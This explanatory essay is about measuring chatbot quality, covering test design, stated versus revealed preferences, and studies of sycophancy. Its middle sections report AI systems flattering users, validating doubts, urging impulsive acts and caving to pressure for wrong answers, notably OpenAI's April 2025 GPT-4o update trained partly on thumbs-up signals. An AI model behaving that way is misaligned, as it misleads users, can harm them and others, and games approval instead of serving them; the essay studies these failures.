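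| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Old and new chatbots on the fixed requests | The chatbot has changed |
| The same chatbot on the fixed and recent requests | The requests have changed |
| The same saved answers, judged last year and this year | The judges have changed |

Saved answers are a stricter check than the old models on Chatbot Arena, because those models were still receiving new requests. Different people should judge the answers each time, since returning judges may remember their earlier verdicts. As with any repeatable test, the charity should withhold some of the fixed requests from its engineers.

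To do any of this, the charity needs to record the date of each result, the version of the chatbot and its instructions, how it found the testers, how many came from each group, and who judged the answers. Seegmiller and Preum could separate WildChat's users by time and place only because its creators had kept the time and approximate location of each conversation. The charity may not want to store personal details about tenants, but it can record that 200 of the 1,000 conversations came from people learning English without identifying them.

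The formula can also help the charity decide when to test again. With failure rates of 1% and 6%, the overall rate reaches 3% when people learning English account for 40% of conversations. If 3% is the most the charity will accept, it could retest when their share reaches 30%, to leave time to fix the problem. It should first check that the old rates still apply. If 6% is still right, 200 new conversations with people learning English should contain about 12 wrong deadlines. Finding 25 would be strong evidence that the rate has risen and that reweighting the old result won't be enough.

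For a group that nobody has tested, the charity can assume the worst case. A group that accounts for 1% of conversations can add at most one percentage point to the overall failure rate, even if the chatbot fails every time. That might be acceptable if the failure is a clumsy letter, but if it could lead to someone losing their home, the charity should test the chatbot with the group before inviting them to use it.

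Before the charity releases a new feature, such as reading photographs, it should have people test the feature on their own documents. It should also retest on a regular schedule, because habits and standards can change slowly, with no single event to signal the change.

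## Which counts when people say one thing and choose another?

A developer who tests two chatbots with the right people and up-to-date requests may still not know which is better, because people can say they want one and then choose the other.

### Five measures

A developer can look at what people say they want, how they rate an answer, which system they choose, how they use it over time, and how they fare. What people say they want is their stated preference, while their choices and use are evidence of a revealed preference. Ratings fall in between because they are opinions, but about an answer the person has just read. How people fare isn't a preference, since someone can end up worse off without knowing it.

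Suppose a job seeker tries two chatbots that comment on cover letters, one frank and one flattering. In a survey, he says he wants frank criticism. After trying both, he gives the flattering one 5 out of 5 and the frank one 4, because the criticism stung. When he applies for the job he wants most, he chooses the frank one. Over the next two months he opens the flattering one more often, mostly in the evening after a rejection. The ten letters he revised with the flattering one lead to one interview, and the four he revised with the frank one lead to two.

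The frank chatbot does better in the survey, the choice and the outcome, while the flattering one does better in the ratings and the amount of use. The amount of use is especially hard to interpret, because he will stop using a chatbot that finds him a job.

### What people report and what records show

Surveys also ask people how they use AI, and their answers can differ greatly from companies' records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys of US adults in which 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health and 16% said they had used AI for companionship. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that only 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were "affective", a category that includes emotional support and companionship.

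These figures could all be right, because the surveys counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Suppose 100 people have 50 conversations each with a chatbot, and 24 of those people each talk about their mental health in six of them. That is 144 of 5,000 conversations, or 2.9%. A company that looked only at its logs might consider this a minor use, even though nearly a quarter of its users had tried it.

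Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In one survey of US teenagers, 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support. In another, 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship. A teenager who chats to a fictional character for fun might say yes to the second question and no to the first.

Shopping shows a similar gap. A July 2026 survey of 2,338 US adults found that 57.51% of those who used AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and almost the same share had decided against buying something because of what a chatbot told them. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that the same person can report both, and that neither figure is a share of conversations.

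Logs can't show how often chatbots change what people buy, because they rarely include what someone bought afterwards. The survey covers what happened later, but people can misremember, or credit a chatbot with a purchase they would have made without it. To find out, a company would have to compare people who received a chatbot's recommendation with similar people who didn't.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

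OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how the company had to decide in April 2025 whether to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, when its measures gave conflicting results.

The trouble began in the last stage of training, when a model writes replies to prompts and several "reward signals" score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

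The updated model then generally did well in the company's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Experts inside the company also talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

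OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive response than to the doubts of a few testers, and released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

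The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up. A good result would have shown that the training had worked, whether or not the answers were better for users.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality, since a single default couldn't suit 500 million people a week.

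The case doesn't show that users' reactions are worthless, since OpenAI says user feedback was among the signals it was watching during the weekend when it decided that the update had gone wrong. OpenAI hasn't published the A/B test results, so outsiders can't tell whether most participants loved the new version or a large minority already disliked it.

OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so we can't conclude from this case that companies should trust their expert testers over their users. If the testers had doubts about every update, those doubts would have been little help in deciding whether to release this one. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

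### Four experiments on agreeable chatbots

OpenAI's account contains no figures, so it can't show how much people in general like sycophancy. Four experiments do provide figures, although their results seem at first to conflict.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who wanted advice about a conflict. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that a Reddit user had described, and read either an AI reply saying they were in the right or one saying they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

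In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. But it seems to have made them worse at resolving conflicts. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict of their own felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as people using the other version did, so many of them probably didn't realise it was flattering them.

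Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, also measured people's choices. They asked 500 people to briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. People then picked the chatbot they would most like to continue talking to. The agreeable one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the roughly 33% expected if people had picked at random. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

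The same researchers ran a longer experiment in which 1,364 people either had no chatbot or talked to one of the three types 12 times over three weeks. Compared with people who had the neutral chatbot, those who had the agreeable one felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people, and their general mood was no different. The researchers told people when to use the chatbots, so the experiment can't show which type they would have chosen to keep using.

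Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three that had extra instructions. One put accuracy first and disagreed when appropriate, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. In automated tests where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

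The researchers then had 200 people use one of the four chatbots to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accurate version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary one 4.41. People also found the accurate version less respectful, but the two sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the chatbots to improve emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

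Naveed and Fain also mention an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality in AI. The lower ratings for the more accurate chatbot don't necessarily contradict that survey, because the accuracy scores came from factual questions, while the ratings came from discussions of opinion. People never compared a true answer with a false one, and they may have disliked the way the accurate version disagreed with them.

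Extra sycophancy did slightly worse in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave each of 1,510 people ten decisions from a set of 30, most of which affected how much money the person would receive. People had to estimate a tax bill, for example, or divide money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then, for about two thirds of the decisions, they spent a few minutes talking to either an ordinary chatbot or one told to make them feel confident in that leaning.

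People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers acted on this choice for a random 1% of participants, so people had some reason to take it seriously.

### Why the results differ

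Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The table lists the comparisons.

| Study | More agreeable version | Less agreeable version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Treats the user as justified | Treats the user as unjustified | People preferred more agreement |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agrees with the user | Stays neutral or challenges | Most people chose agreement |
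| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary chatbot | Puts accuracy first | People preferred the ordinary one |
| Naveed and Fain | Two sycophantic versions | Ordinary chatbot | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Encourages the user's leaning | Ordinary chatbot | People slightly preferred the ordinary one |

Ordinary chatbots are already fairly sycophantic. In the decision experiment, 62% of the ordinary version's arguments supported what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The results of all four studies would make sense if people liked about as much agreement as today's chatbots provide, disliked getting less, and gained little from getting more.

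The choice of comparison also affects how to interpret the harm that Cheng and colleagues found. They compared a chatbot that supported people with one that condemned them, so the condemnation may explain some of the difference. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, and someone who had done nothing wrong might have been right to feel less like apologising after talking to the agreeable chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues used a fairer comparison, but their neutral chatbot was still unusual because a second step removed any remaining validation from its replies.

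The tasks may also explain some of the difference. A person estimating a tax bill gains little from a chatbot that encourages a bad guess, and may notice that it isn't helping. Someone who has just argued with his sister may want comfort more than information. None of these experiments compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one in conversations about personal conflicts, so the explanation based on ordinary levels of agreement remains uncertain for those conversations, where it matters most. Users in the GPT-4o A/B test apparently liked a version more sycophantic than the one they were used to, which is a reason for caution about that explanation.

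Differences in measurement are less of a problem. Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in the discussion experiment, but they had only about 50 people per version, too few to detect a difference as small as 0.07 points. Their result is therefore compatible with the slight dislike that Conlon and Schwardmann found among many more people.

The results on how people fared concern different things, so they only appear to contradict each other. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate than having no chatbot on questions with a correct answer. A chatbot could improve someone's tax estimate and still make her less likely to apologise to a friend.

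Who gives the ratings also matters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three collections of human choices between AI answers in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries.

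The contrast was much larger when a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Meta researchers suggest that visitors may pick what they like, while annotators may think more about values. This explanation is tentative because the collections also contain different requests and answers, and an AI model judged how agreeable each answer was.

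### Does continued use show satisfaction?

A company could reasonably reply that a rating after one conversation matters less than whether people keep coming back for months. The argument that continued use shows satisfaction has several steps:

- People can stop using a chatbot whenever they like.
- They know roughly what it does for them.
- They continue only if, on reflection, they think it is worth their time.
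- Therefore, people who keep using it are satisfied, and a version that they use more satisfies them more.

People can usually stop using a chatbot, since many are free and have competitors. But an employee may have to use the one her company bought, and someone with a year of saved conversations may not want to start again elsewhere.

The claim that people know what a chatbot does for them is weaker. Users often fail to notice errors, and a flattered user may believe that he received an objective opinion. He can compare how two chatbots made him feel, but if he decides not to apologise to a friend, he can't easily tell how an apology would have changed the friendship.

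The earlier steps also don't fully support the conclusion. Someone who keeps using a chatbot may only think it is better than the alternatives. People also sometimes use a product more because it hasn't solved their problem, as the man with the cover letters did.

The main objection is to the idea that people continue only when they think it is worthwhile. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away, even while he is eating from it.

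Their model divides a person into two decision-makers. System 1 reacts impulsively to whatever is in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. The person looks at items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. If an item appeals to System 1, the person automatically goes on to the next. If it doesn't, System 2 decides whether to stay.

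Let q be the chance, after each item, that System 2 still has something to gain from continuing. The person then sees an average of 1/(1 − q) useful items. Let p be the chance that an item appeals to System 1. Once System 2 has had enough, the person will still look at an average of p/(1 − p) more items before getting away. If each useful item is worth v, and the time spent on any item would have been worth W elsewhere, the average benefit of a visit is:

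(v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The table uses invented numbers, with q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1. The useful part of each visit is the same in every row.

| Chance that an item appeals to System 1 (p) | Average items per visit | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

As the items become more tempting, visits grow longer and the person benefits less. If a company A/B tested each step by visit length, it would keep choosing the more tempting version. In the last row, the person would see 19 items per visit, but their System 2 expects a loss, so they don't visit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly quit.

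Longer visits can also be a good sign. If a platform with no such temptation had enough useful material for 14 items, visits would be as long as in the third row, but the average benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The company couldn't distinguish these two cases by visit length alone. In the model, even a company that sincerely wants to please its users can make the same mistake if it assumes that longer visits mean happier people.

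The model is theoretical and was designed for streams of posts and videos. A chatbot's user usually has to type something before the next reply, which gives her a moment to think. But some chatbots make it easy to continue by ending each reply with an offer to do more. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found Reddit users who thought such offers were meant to keep them talking. One person with anxiety described asking ChatGPT for figures about illness, even though she knew they would make her worse, and wished it hadn't simply supplied them.

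This is enough to reject the claim that more use always means more satisfaction, but it doesn't show that most heavy use is like eating crisps. To find out, a company would need to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they spent the time, or give some of them an easy way to limit their use and see how many take it.

### The case for respecting people's choices

Anyone who says people choose against their own interests has to explain who gets to judge those interests. Kleinberg and colleagues side with System 2, but a person's cautious plans aren't always wiser than her impulses. She might plan to work every evening when she would be better off talking to someone. Stated preferences have problems too, since people may tell a survey that they want the truth only because it sounds like the right answer.

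Feeling understood is valuable in itself, so most of the people who chose the agreeable chatbot in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues weren't necessarily making a mistake. Noshin and colleagues read discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025 and found that people facing trauma, mental health problems or isolation often looked for affirmation on purpose. They argue that removing all sycophancy could therefore be misguided. Because their evidence comes from people who chose to post about the subject, it doesn't show how common such users are.

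The measured harm to people's social lives was also small, at 0.19 points on a seven-point scale after three weeks. A company would need a good reason to think this harm would grow before taking away a comfort many people value.

These are strong reasons against forbidding people to use an agreeable chatbot, but weaker reasons for training every chatbot to be as agreeable as its ratings will reward. A company has to pick a default behaviour, and approving of the answers doesn't mean that users chose that behaviour. For example, someone who wants sympathy about her illness hasn't agreed to receive wrong information about her medicine.

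A choice also deserves more respect when people know what they are choosing. The people who tried three chatbots saw no labels and had only three exchanges with each. A company could describe the styles honestly and let people change them at any time. The man looking for work could then turn on frank criticism before writing a letter and turn it off when he needs encouragement. Many people might still choose a chatbot that agrees with them, but their choice would be better informed.

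Chatbots can also harm people other than the user. If a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, some of the harm falls on her, and she never chose the chatbot. Even someone who rejects all paternalism can object to harm of this kind.

### Criteria that change during grading

People don't fully know their criteria for a good answer before they see some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this problem "criteria drift". So a developer who worries that ratings and use can mislead can't rely entirely on judging every answer by criteria people give in advance.

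EvalGen is a tool that helps developers check AI output automatically. An AI model suggests criteria, such as a limit on length, and the developer can edit them or add others. While the tool writes several possible checks for each criterion, the developer marks a sample of answers as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that best match those marks.

Nine practitioners who worked with language models tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also changed their criteria. This happened even to people who had graded some answers before writing any criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. The practitioners revised their standards within one sitting, whereas the standards on Chatbot Arena rose over months.

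The man looking for work might first ask for short, frank comments. After reading "Your second paragraph is dull," he might decide that a comment must also suggest an improvement. He has learned something about what he needs, rather than become inconsistent or harder to please, and his new criterion is probably better than his old one.

The study involved nine developers working on a task that the researchers supplied, so it can't show how often this happens when ordinary users judge advice about their own lives. But the finding is a reason not to treat criteria from an early survey as final. Developers could let people grade a practice set, revise their criteria and regrade the first few answers. They should then stop changing the criteria and apply them to new answers, so that the revisions can't be what raises the score.

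### Deciding in advance which measure counts

A developer can record all five measures in one test, as long as it decides beforehand what to do if they conflict. For example, a company choosing between frank and flattering versions of its cover-letter chatbot could ask job seekers what kind of comments they want, assign each of them to one version at random, and record their ratings and how often they return. After a month, it could record how many interviews each group received, then let the job seekers try the other version and choose which to keep. It should count the interviews before the switch because any later ones could be due to either version.

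The company might decide that interviews count most, since people use this product to get a job. It should count everyone's results, even those of people who quit their version after a day. If the frank chatbot gives excellent advice but is so unpleasant that half its users leave, its group may get fewer interviews overall. This way, the company doesn't need a separate rule for balancing good advice against an unpleasant manner.

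Measuring outcomes requires large groups, though. If about 20% of job seekers get an interview, a test with 1,000 people per version could easily show a difference of up to 3.5 percentage points by chance. If the test finds no clear difference in interview rates, the company could go with the version people choose, since there would be no good evidence that either one makes them less likely to get a job.

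The right rule may depend on the product. For bedtime stories, a company could go by what parents choose, provided the stories are suitable for children. For advice about medicines, a dangerous mistake should block a release however much people like the answers. Emotional support is harder, because a company can't simply count good outcomes. It could ask people several weeks later how they are and whether they are glad they used the chatbot, but it should also say openly that it has judged how much comfort matters compared with honesty.

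The rule should also cover doubts that no existing measure captures. When OpenAI's testers felt that something was off, the company could have run a quick test, for example by asking the old and new versions to comment on the same 200 bad business plans and counting how often each praised them. If the new version had praised clearly more of the plans, that would have been a reason to delay the update, even though the A/B test had gone well.

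Without a written rule, a company can pick whichever measure favours the version it already wants to release. If two versions are equally good, and each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one measure will do so.
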